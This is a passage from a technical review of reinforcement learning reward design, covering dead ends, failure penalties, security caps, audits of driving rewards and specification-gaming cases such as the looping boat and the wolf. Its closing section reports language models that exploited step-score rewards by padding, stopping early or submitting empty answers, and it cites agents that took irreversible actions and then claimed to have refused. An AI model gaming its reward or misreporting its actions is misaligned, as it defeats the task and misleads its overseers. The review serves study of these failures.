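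The method could behave differently in tasks where failure ends the episode. Lidayan and colleagues do not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. Once the potential settles at a positive constant, the shaping therefore acts as a small penalty on each step. This is harmless in Mountain Car, where only reaching the goal ends an episode early, but in a task with a pit or a cliff it would slightly favour falling quickly.

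## Penalties and value caps aimed at dead ends

Potential-based shaping steers an agent towards promising states. Other methods leave that guidance unchanged and target dead ends directly. Some limit how often the agent may choose a move that leads to a dead end, and others give failure a large enough penalty that the agent learns to avoid it.

### Capping the probability of a risky action

In their 2019 paper on dead ends, Fatemi and colleagues proposed a condition called security. If an action leads to a dead end with probability p or more, a secure policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − p. The policy therefore never chooses an action that always leads to a dead end. If an action leads to one 80% of the time, the policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

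The agent has to learn these probabilities. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020), in *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application for the method, describe a second value function, Qₑ, that the agent learns alongside the ordinary one. It has its own reward, which is −1 for reaching a terminal failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. A dead end therefore has a value of exactly −1, however long the agent takes to fail. In general, −Qₑ(s, a) is the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking action a. The security cap is

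π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Qₑ(s, a)

If an action leads to a dead end with probability p, the dead-end outcomes contribute −p to Qₑ, and no other outcome can contribute more than 0. Qₑ is then at most −p, so the cap is at most 1 − p.

The simplest policy of this kind, the secure random walk, chooses each action with probability proportional to 1 + Qₑ. In square 2 of the original corridor, Qₑ is 0 for stepping forward or back and −1 for the side door, so the agent steps forward or back with equal probability and never takes the door. In the corridor with twenty doors, where an agent tossing a coin almost never reaches the goal, a secure random walk with correct values would reach it every time.

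The caps can conflict where every action is dangerous. If the only two actions in a state each lead to failure 90% of the time, both have a cap of 0.1, but the agent must still choose one of them.

Learning the caps also requires failures, so the method mainly prevents repeated falls. Qₑ starts at 0 for every action, so the agent at first explores at random and falls as often as any other untrained agent. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so a state behind the door reaches −1 only after the agent has learned that every action there leads to failure.

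Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri tested the secure random walk on a "bridge game", in which any step off a straight path starts a fall of random length. With three ordinary exploration methods, Q-learning could need millions of episodes on bridges of 11 to 15 squares. The secure random walk learned to cross a 25-square bridge in fewer than 3,000 episodes. The improvement is very large, but the environment contains exactly the problem the method addresses.

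The agent learns the task from the same experience, using the unmodified task reward. The researchers prove that its task values still converge to the correct ones if exploration keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end. Shaping rewards also don't affect Qₑ, so a bonus for going through the door cannot raise the door's cap. But if the bonus makes going through the door optimal, the final policy will still do so unless the designer applies the cap to that policy too.

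### Dead ends in intensive care

In the later medical paper, Fatemi and colleagues applied the idea to recorded data, where the agent cannot explore. They used hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements in four-hour steps, and the researchers grouped treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

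One network estimates the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment, and another estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a true dead end, the first should give 1 and the second 0. The second network serves as a check because estimates from limited data contain errors.

In practice, the researchers raised a "red flag" at much looser thresholds, an estimated 25% for death and 75% for recovery. They chose these values to reduce both missed cases and false alarms. On 2,942 patients held back for testing, they found that:

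- Red flags marked more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%.
- About 2.7% of non-survivors appeared to have entered a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.
- Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of non-survivors and 0.5% of survivors.

The estimates also fell sharply four to eight hours before the first flag, around the time doctors increased treatment. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that treatment choices may have helped push some patients into dead ends, and their networks rated other available treatments as safer.

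The flags clearly help predict who will die, but they are weaker evidence that particular states were dead ends. Survival shows that a red flag was wrong, but nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have lived with another treatment. Doctors may also have treated patients more heavily because those patients were already deteriorating. The researchers did not test the method at another hospital, and they warn against reading the flags as exact mathematical dead ends or using them to withhold care.

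A network trained only on failures can also greatly overestimate risk. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a network for a simulated hopping robot that was trained without discounting and classified every state as unsafe. Each training target either recorded a fall or copied the network's own estimate for the next state, so nothing kept the estimates for safe states from drifting towards failure. In the hospital data, recoveries provide targets that counter this drift.

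Discounting is another way to separate safe states from dead ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 to failure and assumes failure comes within H steps of entering a dead end. Every dead end then has an expected cost of at least γᴴ⁻¹, while a safe state has a cost of 0 under the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, however, that minimum is only about 0.006, so a small estimation error could hide the difference.

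### How large a penalty must be

A designer can also penalize failure in the reward function. The penalty has to outweigh all the reward the agent can collect between the mistake and the failure, even after discounting shrinks the penalty over that time.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a sufficient size. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that failure comes at most H steps after a move into a dead end. The agent then receives −C at every step forever after failing. The most it can get by making the mistake is

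[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe gets at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe choice is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

A single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at failure has the same effect. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this penalty must exceed the amount in the table.

| Steps from mistake to failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
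| 10 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 173 | about 376,000 |

With ten steps and γ = 0.99, the agent can collect rewards worth up to 9.56 before it fails. At the time of the mistake, the penalty is discounted to 0.904 of its full size, so it has to exceed 9.56/0.904, or about 10.6. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives a similar threshold, which grows exponentially with the time to failure, and notes that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty.

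The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller penalty may be enough in a particular task. Suppose the corridor at the fork is worth 3.14 and the door gives an ordinary bonus worth 4.5, with γ = 0.9. If the agent falls into the pit one move after the door, a penalty of just over 1.5 makes the corridor better. The penalty must exceed 3.9 if the agent falls after ten moves, and 264 if it falls after fifty.

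The designer has to identify failures but not the dead ends that precede them. The reward range must include any shaping rewards, so that a penalty above the bound outweighs even an antishaped reward. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects and that a safe action is available. Failure must also be detectable when it happens, but a locked Sokoban level continues until time runs out, so a penalty at the time limit could come 100 steps after the bad push. The discount factor of 0.97 used to train FAR.AI's network would shrink that penalty to less than 5% of its original size.

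Thomas and colleagues combined the penalty with a learned model of the environment. The model simulated ten steps ahead from states the agent had visited, and the agent learned from both simulated and real failures. On four simulated robots, with five runs per method, this gave returns similar to or better than those of several earlier safety methods, with far fewer failures. A larger penalty reduced failures further but slowed learning of the task. The guarantee for learned models holds only if the predicted outcomes always include the true one. In practice, the researchers averaged over several models instead of using the worst prediction. They suspect that using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious.

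Penalizing only some kinds of failure can push an agent towards the others. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that a trained agent ended 69% of its evaluation episodes by walking into lava. Dying from poor health carried a negative reward, but lava ended the episode with no penalty. Once the agent had collected most of the available achievements, its predicted future reward was also close to zero, so it had little to gain by continuing.

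### When giving up is optimal

Research on planning treats the same problem in terms of costs. The planner knows the rules of the environment and looks for the lowest-cost way to a goal. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) studied what happens when reaching a dead end adds a fixed penalty, D.

Charging D only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in a state reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(D + 1). The state's total expected cost is

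ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

This is more than D, so the state counts as worse than a dead end even though the agent could still succeed from it. Raising D does not fix this. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent take the penalty D and stop in any state. Giving up is then optimal wherever the expected cost of continuing exceeds D.

They give an example with two ways to reach a goal. A risky action costs 1 and has an even chance of reaching the goal or a dead end, for an expected cost of 1 + D/2. A safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. Comparing these costs with D gives three ranges:

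| Penalty D | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Give up at once |
| Between 2 and 4 | Take the risky action |
| Above 4 | Take the safe action |

At the fork, the goal reward that the agent forgoes by taking the door has the same role as D.

When every route carries some risk of a dead end, an infinite penalty gives every policy an infinite expected cost, so the policies can't be ranked by cost. Kolobov and colleagues instead rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and break ties by the expected cost of successful attempts. They prove that a large enough finite penalty gives the same optimal policies, but they know of no principled way to choose it in advance. In their tests on 21 planning problems, a penalty of 500, chosen by inspection, was always large enough. Solving the problems with this penalty was at least ten times faster than using the two-part ranking directly.

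### Learning to predict danger

Even a large penalty can stop working if the agent forgets it. A DQN agent learns from a store of recent experience, and failures disappear from that store once the agent avoids them. The network can then lose its low estimates for dangerous moves, and the agent may start making them again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a second network, F, that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps.

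After each catastrophe, the program labels the last k states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It stores the dangerous states separately and trains the classifier F on equal numbers of both kinds, so F continues to recognize dangerous states. When the agent updates its value estimate for a move to state s', the program subtracts λF(s') from the target, where λ sets the strength of this "intrinsic fear".

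The guarantee limits how much task reward the agent can lose. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the original optimal policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. The fear penalty then lowers that policy's average reward per step by at most λε. The best policy under the penalty earns at least as much penalized reward, and removing the penalty cannot lower its reward. Its average task reward is therefore at most λε below the optimum.

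With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. With ε = 0.05, the bound rises to 2, which is more than the agent could earn, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also does not bound the number of catastrophes.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on a hill where the reward rises with height, up to an edge where the agent falls off. The reward is misleading near the edge because climbing still increases it. An ordinary DQN agent learned to stay safe but later went back to climbing and falling. With λ = 40 and k = 5, agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

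On Cart Pole, a k of 5 worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, F predicted danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when the agent could no longer save it. The researchers therefore used a k of 20. Even a k of 20 would have the same problem in a long dead end. If the agent falls into the pit 30 moves after going through the door, the program labels the first states behind the door as safe.

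The results on Atari games were mixed. In *Asteroids*, the agent earned more reward and died less often than an ordinary DQN agent. In *Seaquest*, it earned more but died about as often. In *Freeway*, where points come only from crossing a road, it learned quickly while the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed.

### Comparison with potential-based shaping

| Method | What the designer must know | Can it change the optimal policy? | Protection during learning |
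|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A useful estimate of how promising each state is | No, if the potential is zero wherever an episode stops | Only if the potential steers the agent away from dead ends |
| Security cap | Which endings are failures | No, if it applies only to exploration | Once the agent has failed often enough to learn the caps |
| Failure penalty | Which endings are failures, the range of rewards and the longest delay before failure | Yes | Little at first, unless a model can predict failures |
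| Intrinsic fear | Which states are catastrophes, and how early the agent must react | Yes, but the loss of average reward is at most λε | After the first catastrophes, including against forgetting |

If an ordinary bonus has already made the dead end optimal, adding potential-based shaping leaves it optimal, but a large enough penalty for failure does not. A designer can use both methods by putting the penalty in the task reward and using a potential to speed up learning.

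Intrinsic fear can change the agent's preferences because its penalty is never refunded. Turning the fear signal into a potential, Φ = −λF, would defeat that purpose, since the agent would get the lost reward back when it crashed.

### Recent work on irreversible actions

Most of these methods learn from failures, so they need an agent that can start again after failing. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) analyses agents that cannot start again. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. An agent with a constant risk will eventually fail, but one that learns to reduce its risk quickly enough may survive forever. For example, if the risk per step falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of never failing.

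An agent can reduce the risk of dead ends by asking someone who knows the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that can consult a mentor and apply the answers to similar states. The paper proves that both the algorithm's total loss of reward relative to a benchmark and its number of questions grow more slowly than the length of the task. The average loss per step therefore approaches zero, and the agent asks for help less and less often. This protects the agent better than learning from entering dead ends, but it depends on having a competent mentor and on similar states being similarly dangerous.

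Another approach is to discourage irreversible moves in general. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates how reversible each action is, penalizes less reversible ones, and sometimes returns the agent to an earlier state. The designer does not have to identify failures. However, the last move into a goal is also irreversible, so a large penalty could discourage the agent from reaching it. In many physical tasks, returning to an earlier state is impossible.

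*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether language-model agents that use software tools recognise when they should not act. It finds a related failure, in which some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that better planning cannot remove the consequences of such an action once an agent has taken it. It recommends changing the tools so that actions are reversible by default, or reorganising the work so that irreversible steps come last.

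## Reward functions in practice: audits and reported failures

People also write faulty reward functions by accident, while trying to train a car or a game character to do something useful. Most evidence of these faults comes from reports of individual agents that went wrong. A few researchers have instead examined a defined set of reward functions or designers, which lets them measure how common faults were in that set.

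### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist driving venues. They studied ten in detail and usually had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

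"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight "sanity checks" to published reward functions for autonomous driving. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong order of preference | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
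| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 tolerated more crashes than drunk teenage drivers have |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count; a collision penalty and a repair bill can overlap |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 |

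The shaping rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, but each habit is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports that eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight stated the task reward separately, discussed policy invariance, or used a recognised safe method such as potential-based shaping. Only one discussed a harmful effect, in which a racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line.

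One of the eight came close to potential-based shaping, though the researchers didn't present it that way. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, the reward is based on changes in quantities such as distance along the route and speed. Without discounting, the changes in each quantity add up to its final value minus its starting value. But the car keeps the reward for its progress when a crash ends the episode, which is the problem of potential left over at an exit. Setting the potential to zero when the episode ends would cancel the reward for progress, but the designer would then need a separate reward for arriving.

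### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash a higher return. The table shows undiscounted returns for five of the nine.

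| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Highway, 2019 | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town with a motion planner, 2020 | −3,711.2 | 174.8 | 549.6 |
| Intersection, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

The crash usually scores higher because the collision penalty is small compared with the rewards for moving. On the roundabout, a car at the ideal speed of 5 metres per second earns 4.9 every tenth of a second, so the collision penalty of 10 cancels only about 0.2 seconds of driving. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues describe it, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002, which the car earns back by advancing 0.02 millimetres.

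These figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but the gaps are large. Discounting would not help much, because a car that crashes receives its reward for driving before the penalty for crashing.

The two reward functions that ranked the parked car above the crash were the only two of the ten without shaping. Ten papers are too few to show that shaping caused the errors, but in most of the failed cases a reward for speed or progress gave the crash the higher score.

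The third check estimates how many crashes a reward function tolerates. Suppose a car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

At that point the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance it drives per crash is therefore

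(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

For the intersection, p is 0.835, which gives about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher return than staying parked if the car covers at least 0.11 kilometres per crash. The strictest of the nine functions, for driving through a crowd, requires 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 go about 2,000 times that distance between crashes. For the seven functions that failed the second check, driving has a higher return than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

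A successful trip still has the highest return in all nine cases, so these rewards do not make crashing optimal for a car that can drive safely. The faulty ranking matters when a car cannot yet drive safely or must decide whether to make a risky trip.

Two of the functions also penalize staying parked so heavily that crashing immediately scores better than waiting. The roundabout reward subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, so a parked car loses 50 by the 50-second time limit. Crashing and leaving the lane together subtract only 11. Even without a reward for speed, a car that crashed within the first 39 seconds would score better than one that stayed parked. With the discount factor used in training, parking is worth about −29 and an immediate crash is still worth −11. In the town task, a parked car with a target speed of 60 km/h loses about 10 per second, so after about five seconds it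 has lost more than the crash penalty of 50.

The intersection reward also has a step penalty, but it is small enough to be safe, because waiting until the 20-second limit loses only 1, while crashing loses 10.

Designers may have a practical reason for weak crash penalties. If the penalty is severe, an untrained car may learn not to move at all and so get no driving practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, but recommend either starting from a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training, so that the early leniency doesn't change the final task.

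Rewarding a car for partial progress is difficult even when it never crashes. Suppose its reward is the share of the route it has covered. A car that always stops halfway has the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway.

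*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that driving research still puts too little emphasis on reward design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, and warns that the score is unreliable if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate.

### Thirty people design a reward

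Trial and error seems to be the usual way to design a reward outside driving too. A designer trains an agent, watches what it does, adjusts the reward and tries again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Each person had an hour. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. More than half were PhD students.

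Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent has to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A participant's reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' final reward functions had the right optimal policy. Only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% therefore failed to specify the task correctly in at least one layout, even though the task was very small.

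One participant's reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets about 0.5 per step. An agent that fetches food gets more while it eats, but it has to keep walking back to drink. Suppose it eats for ten steps before it becomes thirsty again. If the food is three steps from the water, the round trip averages about 0.71 per step, so eating is better. If the food is nine steps away, the average falls to about 0.50 even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there. It would arrive without thirst only 39% of the time, so the actual average is lower and staying at the water is better. As with the corridor at the fork, the reward function worked over a short distance but failed over a longer one.

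Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to participants' habit of ranking the four conditions by how good each one seemed. While designing their rewards, 83% did this, but only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time. For example, being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so it seems natural to give it a higher reward. If that reward is too high, the agent has no reason to eat. This resembles the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues describe, because quenching thirst matters only as a means to eating.

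All the available algorithms could learn without shaping, from a plain reward of 1 for each step the agent was not hungry, but 97% of participants used a different one. In a later test of 107 reward functions from these sessions, all of them correct for the easier layouts, the plain reward worked best with both PPO and A2C.

People who design a reward function by trial and error can also overfit it to the settings they test it with. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, using discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the functions under each discount factor by how well the agents did the task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was correct for the easier layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier version that did much better with at least one of three standard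 algorithms.

The study is good evidence that trained people easily make such errors, but its percentages come from one game, a one-hour session and mostly student participants. It also provides little evidence about dead ends, because the participants' typical mistake produced a reward loop. An agent that stays at the water can leave to find food at any time.

### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

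The best-known stories about faulty rewards also describe loops.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. If a circle is 40 metres across and the goal is far away, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer in one half of each lap and 40 metres farther away in the other. At a reward of 1 per metre of approach, the agent earns 40 per lap. Subtracting 1 per metre of retreat would reduce this to zero. Steady circling avoids falling over, which is the irreversible failure in this task.

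Ng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a soccer-playing robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

In OpenAI's example, an agent played *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, collided with other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

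None of these agents had entered a dead end, because each could have stopped looping and gone on with its task. The bicycle could still ride to the goal, the robot could kick the ball, and the boat could return to the course.

The boat trained on the game's own score, with no shaping added, whereas the bicycle and the soccer robot had shaping rewards that their designers could have replaced with potential-based ones. Adding potential-based shaping to the boat's reward would still have left looping the better choice, because looping scored higher than finishing the race normally.

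### The wolf that ran into a rock

A 2021 case from China is closer to a dead end, because the agent ended its own episode by failing. The ChinAI newsletter issue *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* translates an article from the outlet AI Era about a simulated wolf that was supposed to catch sheep. The article includes the reward values and an explanation from one of the game's designers, who uses the name Sdust. The wolf received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 per second. After 20,000 rounds of training, it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock.

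The inequality for early termination shows that hitting the rock at once was not the best policy for a wolf able to catch sheep. Doing so gives a return of −1, while catching a sheep after t seconds gives 10 − 0.1t, which is lower only if the chase takes more than 110 seconds. The newsletter gives no time limit, but a chase in a small game is unlikely to take that long.

The calculation is different for a wolf that cannot yet hunt. Once an unsuccessful chase has lasted more than 10 seconds, the wolf has lost more reward than it would by hitting the rock. If every chase takes a minute, whether or not it succeeds, the wolf must succeed more than half the time for chasing to score better than the −1 for hitting the rock. Until then, it scores higher by running into the rock, which gives it no practice at hunting.

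This explanation fits the account of the designer, Sdust, who blamed too little training. The wolf did learn to catch sheep when training continued. A larger penalty for hitting the rock would probably have helped earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, Zhou and colleagues' rule would require a penalty of more than 10, instead of 1.

The wolf therefore belongs with the misled learners. DeepMind (2020) attributes specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its task, to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". The boat fits this description because its loop earned more than finishing. The wolf's reward was also badly chosen for learning, but catching sheep was still the better policy, and the wolf learned it with more training.

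Some retellings omit this distinction. *The Only Winning Move is Not to Play* (2021), a personal blog post about what appears to be the same game, describes dying at the start as the strategy the agent judged best because the game was too hard. The reported reward values support that judgment only for a wolf that rarely catches anything.

The wolf is a useful example but not strong evidence. The account reached English readers through a news article and a translation, and it includes no training curves or repeated runs.

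### Why loops may be reported more often

One well-documented case is enough to show that a fault can happen, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the similar projects that went well or the failures that designers fixed without mentioning them. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suggest that trial and error had probably removed any before publication.

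Loops may really be more common than dead ends that maximise the shaped reward, because a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly can be far smaller than a one-time bonus and still change the best policy, as in the fork example.

Loops are also easier to recognise than dead ends. A boat that circles a lagoon in flames while its score rises is plainly exploiting its reward, and it makes a memorable video. An agent that enters a dead end usually just crashes, dies or gets stuck, as untrained agents often do, so the designer may conclude that it needs more training. The wolf attracted attention partly because it ran into the rock consistently, and because many Chinese internet users saw in it their own exhaustion at work.

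Incomplete reporting makes dead ends even harder to identify. Only three of the eight driving papers that used reward shaping reported the return their agents earned. Most of the eight compared agents on other measures, such as how often they crashed. Without the return, a reader cannot tell whether a car crashed because crashing earned a high return or because the agent had not learned to collect the reward available for driving safely.

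Knox recommends writing the task reward first, then adding any shaping as a separate function, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is getting better at collecting the shaping reward but worse at the task. If both stall even though a successful episode would have a much higher shaped return, the agent has probably been misled, as the wolf was.

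## Language models trained with step rewards and length penalties

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematics problems, repair software and operate websites. The task reward usually comes at the end, when a program checks the result. Like the designers of driving rewards, developers often add rewards for intermediate steps, and some also penalize length.

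### What a language model cannot take back

A wrong step in a model's written reasoning is rarely a dead end, because the model can notice the error a few lines later and correct it. But it cannot withdraw a submitted answer, restore a file it deleted without a copy, or recover a budget it has used up. In *PACE*, for example, a model solving Sokoban puzzles can make only six decisions, each covering one or more moves. If the puzzle is unfinished after the sixth, the model gets no reward for success, even if every box could still reach a target.

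Ending the response is also irreversible, so a model that stops before giving an answer cannot recover, and it can fail this way after any step.

### Adding up step scores

A process reward model is a second network that scores each step of a solution. Some developers train it on steps that people have marked as right or wrong. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled the steps automatically. A language model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

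This label records whether the answer can still be reached, so the resulting score would make a sensible potential. Adding up the scores treats them as rewards instead, the confusion of reward with value that Marklund and colleagues describe. Gao and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a correct answer and a weight of 1 to each step score, which is at most 1. Six unnecessary steps that score 0.9 each then earn 5.4, more than the correct answer.

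With step scores added to its reward, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct learned to pad its solutions. In one response it wrote a long series of steps, the later ones only a word or an emoji, and earned a return of 146.42. This padding is a reward loop that also uses up the space the model has for an answer. Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass through the data and fell further afterwards.

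Summed scores can also teach a model to stop too soon. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give an example from training in which a response had nine steps. The first three planned the solution and the other six carried it out, with some errors. Their scores were

0.97, 0.75, 0.99 for planning

0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32 for solving

The whole response earned a reward of 2.54, but the planning steps alone earned 2.71. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the plan, and it learned to plan without solving the problem.

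Training collapsed after 25 updates, even in a version that also rewarded correct answers on some problems. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The score kept falling after that, according to the team's published training records, *Logs of PURE*.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and every later step receives 0. In the example, the first seven steps receive −0.70 and the last two receive 0, so the planning steps no longer earn anything. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

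weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the step's score and T is 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest scores.

The table gives average benchmark scores for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum of step scores only | 49.3 |
| Minimum of step scores, plus correct answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

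These scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect later failures. With step scores alone, the model began to exploit the scorer at about update 270. It replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it rates each step without information about whether anything follows.

Scoring a reply by its minimum step reward favors such replies, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. One harmless sentence therefore scores higher than an honest attempt with one doubtful step. The model submitted an empty answer, a dead end in the strict sense, because that earned more reward than attempting the problem. In the reported runs, checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

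Another drawback of the minimum is that an early error lowers the return even if the model later fixes it. The rule is therefore better suited to tasks where a mistake can't be undone than to tasks where the model can recover.

Other developers have had less success with process rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including scores from another language model and rule-based checks of intermediate values. None gave a useful learning signal on either of the two datasets or at any of the three model sizes tested.

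### Paying for differences between scores

Gao and colleagues tried two other remedies for padding. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. Extra steps can no longer add reward, but every step that scores below the threshold reduces it, so the model has a reason to stop early unless the reward for a correct answer is large enough to offset the penalties.

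The second, Delta, pays step k the difference

score(k) − score(k + 1)

The next-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets none. Over a whole response, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first step's score and the reward for a correct answer.

This looks like potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the wrong neighbour. If the score is the potential, and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for step k should be

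score(k) − score(k − 1)

with a potential of zero at the end. All the shaping rewards from step k onward would then add up to −score(k − 1), which nothing the model writes next can change.

Under Delta, the rewards from step k onward add up to score(k). Delta subtracts that score from the previous step's reward, so a learner that judges each step by the rewards from that step onward never counts the deduction against the step that earned the score. Each step keeps its own score but no longer benefits from the scores of later steps. With a weight of 5 for a correct answer, a step that scores 1 can look better than one that scores 0 even if it lowers the chance of success by almost 20 percentage points. Delta therefore limits the damage from misleading scores but does not guarantee policy invariance.

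A true potential would keep the guarantee, but it would not guide a learner that scores each step by the undiscounted sum of all later rewards.

| Reward added to correct answers | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Step scores, summed | 11.16% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
| Delta | 30.68% |
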